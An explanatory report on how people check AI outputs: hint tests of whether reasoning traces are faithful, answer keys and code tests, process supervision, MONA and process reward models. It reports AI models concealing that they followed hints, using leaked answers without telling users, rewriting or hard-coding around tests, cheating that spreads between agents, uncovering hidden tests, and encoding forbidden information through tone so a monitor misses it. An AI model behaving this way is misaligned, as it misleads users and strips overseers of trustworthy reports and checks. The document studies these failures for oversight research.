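Suppose a model solves x² = 4x by dividing both sides by x, and answers x = 4. Dividing by x is valid only when x is not 0, and the model missed the solution x = 0 because it didn't treat that case separately. A reader can confirm that 4 is a solution by substituting it into the equation, just as a drawn route confirms that there is a way through the maze, but this doesn't show that 4 is the only solution.

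A reader can check ten sentences for contradictions by comparing all 45 pairs. Finding an omission is harder because the reader has to know what the explanation should have contained. Working that out means redoing much of the reasoning the explanation was supposed to save the reader from doing. Omissions are easier to find with an existing checklist. For example, a pharmacist who always looks for a patient's allergies will notice when a recommendation doesn't mention them.

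A model may also leave out something it had taken into account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In some transcripts, the translation suggested that the model had treated a caveat as important, but the reply didn't mention it. These translations are themselves AI-written explanations and could be wrong. Anthropic applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the examples don't show how common such omissions are.

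### Testing faithfulness with hints

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know what influenced an answer, and usually they don't. The hint experiment avoids this problem by adding an influence deliberately. Researchers take a question that the model answers correctly and ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its explanation mentions the cue.

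*CRoS* (2026) scores a model by the share of its switched answers whose explanations acknowledge the hint's influence. If a model switches on 40 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint's influence in 10 of those, it scores 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because a faithful explanation needn't mention something that made no difference. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, since a model can pick the hinted option of a multiple-choice question by chance.

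In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted models' written reasoning and found that the answers often stayed the same, so the models had not always relied on what they wrote. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested how often reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering, acknowledged using hints. Two later papers report different rates from those tests, but in both the models usually left out the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the acknowledgment rate below 20%, while *Lie to Me* (2026) gives 39% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

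The rate also depends on the method used to identify acknowledgments. In the *Lie to Me* experiment, it was 69.7% when one AI model judged the traces and 82.6% with a method that relied partly on keywords. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Comparing rates from different papers is therefore risky, although both methods ranked the models in this experiment in the same order.

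### Asking models to disclose

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, using multiple-choice questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. When the instructions only asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Also telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference (21.8%).

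The 20.7% figure covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint, so it doesn't support Mehta's conclusion that about 80% of influences go unreported. In one example, a model correctly explains that GDP stands for gross domestic product and doesn't mention a tag that marks another answer as verified. The tag may not have affected its answer. The breakdown of outcomes gives a more useful number. Models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in 382 (10%) of the main experiment's 3,819 trials without an instruction to disclose. Some of these were probably ordinary mistakes.

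Telling the models to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100% in the main experiment. It also led them to report hints in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%) that contained none. The real rate of false reports may be lower, because Mehta identified reports by searching for words such as "hint", "tag" and "notice", so a reply saying that the model had noticed no hints could apparently count as a report of one.

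With the instruction, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and models chose the hinted answer in 53.2% of trials instead of 29.5%. Neither measure depends on the word search. The questions were not matched across conditions, so harder questions may explain some of this, but drawing attention to a misleading hint could well make a model more likely to follow it.

Disclosure can increase without this drawback. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes an attempt to encourage acknowledgment by adjusting a model's internal activity. In one model, Gemma-3 12B, acknowledgment rose from 47% to 54% and hidden use of the cue fell from 48% to 42%, while total use stayed almost constant. The improvement was modest, and the other models' overall acknowledgment rates hardly changed.

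### Hints that need working out

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They gave each of 11 models 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer. A simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag beside the question, while a complex hint gave it as a puzzle, such as finding the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, counting letters from A = 0. Here the sum is 23 + 3 = 26 and the remainder is 2, so the hinted answer is C.

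All 11 models followed simple hints without saying so more often than they would have chosen the same answer by chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always showed the calculation.

Emmons and colleagues had proposed an explanation for this pattern in 2025, after testing Gemini models. If a model can't do a calculation without writing it down, then acting on the result leaves evidence in the trace. The calculations a model can do without writing vary, though. Claude Opus 4.8 could find remainders of products of large numbers almost as accurately without a trace as with one. This is easier than it looks, because the remainder on dividing by 4 depends only on the last two digits of each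 number. But models will presumably be able to do more calculations without writing as they improve.

Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the models were unable to solve the puzzles without writing out their working or were less likely to follow a hint once they had spelled it out. The models also often showed their working when they didn't need to. But nobody had told the models to hide anything, and a model trained to avoid detection might behave differently.

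Training can change what unfaithful traces look like. Dhoot and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3, an open model, saved at successive stages of training. After learning to imitate example answers, the model followed simple hints 19% of the time and concealed doing so in 43% of those cases. Its traces sometimes showed the conflict openly, for instance by deriving C and then choosing B because B was the answer given in the metadata. After further training on preferred and rejected answers, the model followed hints less often (15%) but concealed doing so in 57% of those cases. It was now more likely to construct a new argument for the hinted answer, which a reader would find harder to recognise as a rationalisation. These results come from one model family, and other developers' training may have different effects.

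### When unfaithfulness matters

A valid proof holds however the model came up with it. Fok and Weld make the same point about everyday decisions, which people often reach by intuition and justify later. The justification is still useful if someone else can check it. Conversely, a printout of all the weights of a large statistical model would be a perfectly faithful account of its decision but almost useless for checking that decision.

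Fok and Weld limit this argument to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a system or predict how it will behave elsewhere. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan because the applicant has changed jobs often. A bank employee can confirm the job history and agree that it justifies the decision under the bank's rules. But these checks don't show whether the model would have approved the same application under a different name. To find out, the employee would have to change the name and run the model again, using the same method as the hint experiment.

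Anthropic's coding tests show how much the reader's purpose matters. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks whose solution was already somewhere in the files, for example in a newer version of the same software. Claude Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A user who only wants working code may not mind. But someone who takes the result as evidence that the model can fix such bugs unaided would be misled, and rereading the final message wouldn't reveal that the model had used a leaked answer.

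Traces can still be useful evidence about a model's intentions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring them for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. This advantage may be shrinking, though. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from Astra's traces. OpenAI adds that this finding comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading traces.

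If a model's trace contains a plan to cheat, that is a good reason to investigate. Finding no such plan is weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat, and it is weaker still if the model could have worked out the plan without writing it down.

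## Checking the outcome

When a reader can't tell whether an explanation is sound, it may still be possible to test the answer. The result of that test doesn't depend on how persuasive or well reasoned the explanation is.

### How a result becomes a pass or a fail

To mark a model's response against an answer key, a program finds the final answer and compares it with the key. Whole numbers must match exactly, but measurements need some tolerance. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) set engineering problems and accepted a number if it was within about 0.2% of the correct value or within roughly one unit in the last digit shown. Its program also converted units, so 2,500 mm matched 2.5 m. On 300 responses, the program agreed with human experts 93.0% of the time, although the researchers had used the same responses to adjust some of its settings.

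Programmers test code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. SWE-bench, a widely used collection of coding tasks, tests AI models this way on real problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, but not the tests written for the developers' own fix. It then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch must pass the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, which check whether the problem is solved. It must also pass tests that worked both before and after that fix, which check whether the patch has broken something else.

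A forecast that gives a chance of rain needs a score instead of a pass or a fail. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the true chance of rain is p, a forecaster who says q can expect an average score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

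This is lowest when q = p, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true chance. One day's score is mostly luck, so it takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

### Using the result as a reward

Developers use the same checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. *Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest reward, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports using this reward to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 9,000 math problems. The model attempted each problem eight times and earned 1 for each correct final answer.

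Once someone has written the answer key or the tests, marking a million more attempts takes only computer time. A model also can't easily earn the reward by being persuasive. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved up to 70% of the wrong answers from a model trained with RLHF, but an accurate answer key would have rejected all of them.

However, a score of 1 or 0 carries very little information. A 1 rewards everything in the attempt, including any mistakes that happened not to affect the result. Yu and colleagues give the example of a sorting program that passes every test, and so earns the full reward, but uses a slow method. For a list of a million items, it might take around a trillion steps, while a better method would take about twenty million.

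### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Mang and colleagues studied how a model trained on final answers reaches correct answers through incorrect reasoning. Four annotators examined its solutions to problems from four collections and sorted the flaws into six types.

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0, when x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
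| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after some confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

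These flaws aren't equally serious. A teacher might take off one mark for the unchecked division, but cancelling digits is a useless method that happened to work.

To find out where the miracle steps came from, the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Luck is a poor explanation, because in one of the collections every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorised some answers in earlier training, but they haven't shown this directly. If they are right, rewarding final answers encourages a model to recall the answer and write working to go before it.

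The researchers also tested stronger models on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers (13.8%), 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 (29.6%), 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 (42.3%) and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%).

We can't infer from these percentages how often the models reason badly in general. The researchers picked questions on which a weaker model had reached the right answer only by bad reasoning, and 32 questions are too few to rank the models reliably. All four models date from 2025. But the experiment shows that the problem wasn't confined to small models.

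To fix this, the researchers rewarded the reasoning as well as the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, and a smaller model learned to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. This score replaced the earlier reward of 1 or 0. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and had more steps that could go wrong.

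The competition problems had answers from 0 to 999, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and sound reasoning. Training with rubrics raised the share solved from 26.7% to 62.6%. Requiring sound reasoning matters a great deal because random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

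Even with rubrics, 17.6% of the solutions that got full marks were flawed. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that the smaller model learned from, and judged the final solutions, so the trained model might have learned to write solutions that Gemini favours. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's judgements with people's and found no such bias. They didn't separate the benefit of the rubrics from that of a strong teacher model.

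Engineering solutions show similar problems. Gull and colleagues recomputed the calculations that 11 models displayed and found an apparent slip in the working behind 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers, depending on the model. An expert ruled on 189 of these slips and confirmed 171. However, recomputing can't catch a wrong principle. When the researchers planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers, their numerical checks found none.

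### Wrong keys and weak tests

Outcome checks also fail when the answer key is wrong. Gull and colleagues generated their problems and answers from 150 templates, so an error in one template could put many wrong answers in the key. After automated checks and screening by AI models, most expert reviewers still rejected 15 of 147 templates. The experts needed six rounds to approve all 150.

Tests for programs are harder to get right, because a program can behave correctly on every tested input and wrongly on an untested one. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch for Django, software for building websites. The patch changed the function that makes special characters safe to display. This affected a second function, which turns web addresses into links, and the patch left out a change that the second function needed. It still passed every test, because the developers' tests checked the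 first function's output but not the second's.

Several groups have estimated how often wrong patches pass by rechecking patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of two such efforts, PatchDiff and *SWE-ABS* (2026). In a third, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), an AI auditor looked for inputs on which a patch from Claude Opus 4.8 failed and the developers' own fix succeeded.

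| Study | Passing patches | Further check | Patches that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff | 877 | All of the developers' available tests | 68 (7.8%) |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 | New tests designed to expose wrong patches | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Ma and colleagues | 425 | AI search for differences from the developers' fix | 134 (31.5%) |

The patch passed the tests on 85.0% of all tasks and also survived the audit on 58.2%, so nearly a third of the passing patches failed the audit. Ma and colleagues report this share as 26.8% of passing patches, but 26.8% is the difference between the two rates and is therefore a share of all tasks.

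A patch that differs from the developers' fix isn't always wrong, though. The PatchDiff researchers used generated tests to find 260 patches that behaved differently from the developers' version. They examined 77 by hand and judged 22 incorrect, four correct and 51 uncertain. A bug report often doesn't specify what a program should do in unusual cases, so the 31.5% may include some acceptable patches.

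In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a more practical standard, asking whether maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, would accept the patch. Four maintainers reviewed 265 AI patches that had passed the tests, along with human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches.

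The maintainers rejected some patches for having bugs or breaking other code, and others for being verbose or ignoring the project's style, so not all of the rejected half were wrong. The models also couldn't respond to comments, which human developers usually can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may well do better.

Tests can also reject good work. This seems uncommon on SWE-bench Verified, where the maintainers in METR's study found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only 1 of 27 tasks. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Some tests enforce details that the instructions never mention, while others check too little. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

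*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) uses AI judges to look for overly strict tests. On the tasks that the judges flagged, 90% of failing patches failed only the tests of the requested change, compared with 51% on tasks that neither judge flagged. We would expect this if many patches were failing on technicalities, but a patch that didn't fix the bug and broke nothing else would fail the same way.

Adding tests can't fix both problems, because an extra test can only turn passes into failures. It can reject bad patches that used to pass, but a test that is too strict will reject good ones. According to Wu and colleagues, the SWE-ABS researchers had to revise or delete new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the developers' own fix.

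### Mistakes that the code doesn't reveal

Tests can still catch mistakes that a reviewer cannot recognise. In three small experiments, Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of 15 short programs and had AI models review the code five times without a specification. The experiments compared these reviews with scenarios, which are tests written in near-ordinary English. A scenario might state that a list of ten items, shown five to a page, should have items six to ten on its last page.

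Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. Results were mixed on the other ten programs, which broke field-specific rules. One program swapped the fuel reserves for jets (30 minutes) and piston aircraft (45 minutes). Claude declared the swapped figures correct in all five reviews, but Gemini caught the mistake every time. Another program ignored a rule about which medical codes can serve as a main diagnosis, and four AI reviewers missed this in all 20 attempts. In the experiment that included these two programs, the reviewers found the bug in 57 of 100 reviews, while the scenarios caught all five bugs.

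The comparison favours the scenarios because their author knew where the bugs were. Someone writing real tests has to anticipate mistakes that nobody has found yet. The experiments are also very small, and Zietsman treats them only as a sign of which way the evidence points. Still, the reviewers' difficulty is understandable, because code for a 45-minute reserve looks as tidy as code for a 30-minute one. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule needs it written down.

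### Gaming the check

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is scored. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that most scores stand in for something harder to measure. For example, passing tests stands in for working code. During training, a successful cheat gets the same score of 1 as an honest solution, which makes cheating more likely.

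Some models look up the answer instead of working it out. Rogero reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding software, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor judged that 63% of the successes came from retrieving a known solution. In those cases, as with the leaked answers in Anthropic's coding tests, a pass was no evidence that the model could fix the bug unaided.

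*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads among AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. Each agent received a programming problem with a test whose expected answer was deliberately wrong, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

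When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions. In the first round, while this record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents that weren't given it.

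When agents saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated, since even a rejected cheat showed them how to get past the faulty test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating seems to depend heavily on the task.

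How often agents cheat also depends on the model. After seeing one accepted cheat, 96% of agents running one version of GPT-5.6 cheated, as did 58% of those running another version, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because most of the experiments used a single model and began with a planted cheat, and no agent could pass the faulty test without cheating.

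Something similar happened at Google DeepMind, which set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that one agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread within 27 minutes. About 14% of the agents cheated, and a quarter reported it.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, since an agent can't write code around inputs it has never seen. The tests still have to be correct and stay hidden. Rogero cites a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to uncover a task's hidden tests. Reading the code is a useful second check. A line that returns 7 for one particular input looks suspicious to any reader, and the reviewer that read the code in Vaid's experiment missed only one cheat.

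### Repeating the check on varied cases

Checking many different cases can show whether a method is reliable, even when nobody can see the method. A model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes will almost certainly fail on the next fraction a marker picks at random.

Gull and colleagues generated 15 versions of each engineering problem with different values, some of which required a different equation. GPT-5.4 mini scored 96.9% overall but solved all 15 versions of only 72.0% of the problems. Across the 11 models, the share of problems solved in every version ranged from 31% to 90%. A test with one version of each problem would have hidden most of this difference.

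If a method gives the right answer in a proportion q of cases, it passes n independent checks with probability qⁿ. A method that works 80% of the time passes 15 checks in a row only 3.5% of the time, but one that works 99% of the time does so 86% of the time. Fifteen passes are therefore good evidence against a high failure rate but do little to rule out a low one. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a checker needs about 300 passes in a row. The cases also have to be a random sample of those that matter, because a method can work on every textbook problem and fail on an unusual one.

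Even if all of a model's answers turn out to be correct, that is evidence only about the answers, so someone who learns a rule from the model's explanations could still learn the wrong rule.

### Outcomes that come too late

A doctor choosing a treatment can't wait ten years to see whether the patient survives, and a developer can't reward a forecast about 2060 until 2060. People often use an earlier sign instead, such as whether a tumour shrinks. But a treatment can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer, so this check may reward the wrong thing.

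Rare failures cause a similar delay. Suppose an engineer claims that a type of dam fails less than once in 10,000 years of operation. By the same calculation as before, confirming this from results alone would take about 30,000 years of operation without a failure, such as 1,000 dams standing for 30 years each.

Other outcomes are too dangerous to observe. Nobody should test the emergency plan for a nuclear reactor by causing a meltdown. Running an AI agent to see what it does can also cause harm before anyone can judge the outcome. For example, Rogero describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on tests.

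## Checking each step

Other engineers can check a claim about a dam's safety by going through the calculations behind it, without waiting thirty years to see whether the dam holds. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought gave this ability to check work before its outcome is known as their first reason for supervising an AI system's process. Nobody can yet score a forecast of a vaccine's effects decades from now, but people can judge whether the reasoning behind it is sensible. They worried that AI trained only on outcomes would improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as persuading people in short conversations, and would lag at long-term planning and policy.

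Another argument for checking each step is that if developers never score a system on its results, it can't learn to exploit flaws in that score. It may still exploit the way people judge its steps.

Ought's example was a review of research on whether iron supplements would help someone. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, assesses whether each one studied similar people in a randomised trial with little risk of bias, discards those that fail, and combines the rest. A person can demonstrate or check each of these tasks separately. The approach therefore depends on breaking a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, which Ought called the fundamental problem.

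Stuhlmüller and Byun also saw why developers might not do this. Training all the parts of a system together almost always improves any single measure of performance, but the parts then stop having separate meanings. This had already happened in image recognition and language processing, where the older, more structured systems could no longer compete.

### A plan or a hope

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, examines Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea. The AI proposes a step, people sometimes audit the proposal, and the AI is trained on their verdict, never on what happens after someone carries out the step. Unlike Ought's version, Karnofsky's lets the AI think in private for hours before each proposal.

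Byrnes first objected that this confused the plan, which is to score the steps that the AI prints out, with the hope that those steps describe everything important it is doing. He later accepted that the method solves a narrower problem, because training can't directly reward an AI for gaining influence in the world if no reward depends on events in the world. But he thinks the AI could still develop long-term goals. To predict what an auditor will approve, it has to form expectations about the future, and training may turn some of these into preferences. He also expects its explanations to gradually become more manipulative wherever auditors can't check them.

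Byrnes's objection about context also applies to much more ordinary systems. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor can't tell without knowing a lot about the design so far. Recognising that the question is reasonable isn't enough, because the AI is only trying to please the auditor. The auditor has to pick this proposal out of perhaps a million similar ones as the one that advances the project. Byrnes thinks the auditor could have to redo much of the work, and he expects process-based systems to be far less capable as a result. He says his view depends on assumptions about how future AI will work, and that his complaints may have good answers.

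### Rewarding foresight

A later version of the idea goes by the name MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model to choose the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + expected future rewards

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement:

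immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. Training with MONA produced better programs, though the measured reward was lower.

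In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning made decisions too accurate to be possible without knowing nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing, because the model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described one Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but said that an English applicant with identical finances needed "careful consideration". The model trained with MONA was about as accurate as it could be without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

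Both training methods used the same scores for each step, but ordinary reinforcement learning also rewarded the first step for the success of the second. Scoring each step therefore doesn't prevent gaming if the final result still influences how the model learns to take earlier steps. The tasks were artificial, had only two steps and were designed to include a tempting way to cheat, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

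The cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on results. In the loan task, they had a fixed model make the decision from the rewritten application, then scored the application by that model's success. The model in training learned to influence the fixed model through tone, just as it had influenced itself.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just hard-codes the expected test outputs. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant, and an overseer would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

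### Process reward models

Most research on step-by-step checking has had the more modest aim of helping models solve mathematics problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's method. The researchers first trained a model to write each step of a solution on its own line. People then labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first incorrect step. Neutral covered steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The researchers then trained another model, the process reward model, to predict these labels. It reads a solution once and gives each step a probability of being correct.

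To compare whole solutions, the researchers multiplied these probabilities:

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here k is the number of steps, pᵢ is the probability that step i is correct, assuming that the earlier steps are, and S is the probability that every step is correct. One of their problems asks for the numerator x of a fraction that equals 2/5 and has a denominator 7 less than three times x. The table scores two possible solutions, using invented probabilities.

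| Step | Sound solution | Score | Flawed solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.99 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.95 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.20 |
| 3 | x = 14 | 0.90 | x = 7 | 0.95 |
| Product | | 0.85 | | 0.19 |

The last step of the flawed solution gets a high score because it follows from the step before, but the product stays low.

Multiplying the step scores penalises long solutions. Twenty steps that each score 0.97 give 0.54, while three steps that each score 0.90 give 0.73, even though every step in the longer solution scores higher. Some researchers use the lowest step score instead, which would favour the longer solution here.

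The simplest way to use these scores is to generate many solutions to a problem and pick the highest-scoring one. Developers can also use the scores in training. Uesato and colleagues had a model propose 96 versions of each step, kept the one the process reward model scored highest, and continued from there. They then trained the model to imitate the resulting solutions.

### The early experiments

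Uesato and colleagues compared several ways of training a model on grade-school problems and of choosing among 96 solutions to each problem. In the table, "reasoning errors" means the share of solutions with right answers that have at least one wrong step.

| Trained on | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong answers | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
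| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Scorer trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Scorer trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers gave nearly as many right answers as training on human-written solutions, but worse reasoning. One solution used the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" to reach the right number of face masks.

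The scorer trained on final answers reduced reasoning errors surprisingly well. Its predictions matched 85% of the step labels, but only 77% of the final-answer labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps may be more likely to lead to a good result.

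The reasoning error rates are less certain than they look, because annotators often disagreed. The 3.5% averages two annotators' judgments: both found an error in only 0.5% of the solutions, while at least one did in 6.5%. For the model trained on final answers, in the first row, those figures were 7.9% and 31.7%. The gap between these two models is convincing by either measure, but we can't conclude anything from the difference between 3.5% and 4.4%.

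Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and many more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their latest process reward model, since the model must have missed at least one mistake in each. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made labels 2.6 times as useful.

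In the main test, a model based on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the process reward model chose one solution per problem. Its choice had the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. A scorer trained on final answers did only slightly better than majority voting, and the process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

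The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of label varied. Training on step labels still gave better results. But in all these tests, a chosen solution counted as correct if its final answer was right. The results show that judging steps is a good way to find right answers, but not how many of the chosen solutions had flawed reasoning.

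### Labels from continuations

Labelling 800,000 steps by hand is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a model that finishes the solution. To label a step, this model writes several continuations from it, and a program compares their final answers with the key. The label is

number of continuations that reach the right answer / number of continuations

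If six of eight continuations from a step succeed, the step scores 0.75. A simpler version scores the step 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Training on these scores raised the accuracy of a small model, Mistral-7B, from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder ones. Using a scorer trained on final answers instead produced gains about three fifths as large.

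The label measures how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. If a model cancels the sixes in 16/64, every continuation will probably end with 1/4, so this invalid step gets full marks. A correct first step in a difficult proof gets 0 if the model that finishes the proof always makes a mistake later. This method still judges each step by outcome, so it still misses flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer.

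Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the effect by training process reward models on labels from people, an AI judge or continuations. They then tested whether each model could locate the first wrong step in a solution, or mark the solution as having none. Locating the exact step is harder than flagging a flawed solution, so the "errors located" figures in the table would be lower than an ordinary hit rate.

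| Source of labels | Training examples | Errors located, grade-school problems | False alarms | Errors located, hardest problems | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 53.1% | 4.7% | 29.8% | 13.7% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 44.0% | 1.0% | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 62.3% | 8.8% | 12.1% | 45.6% |

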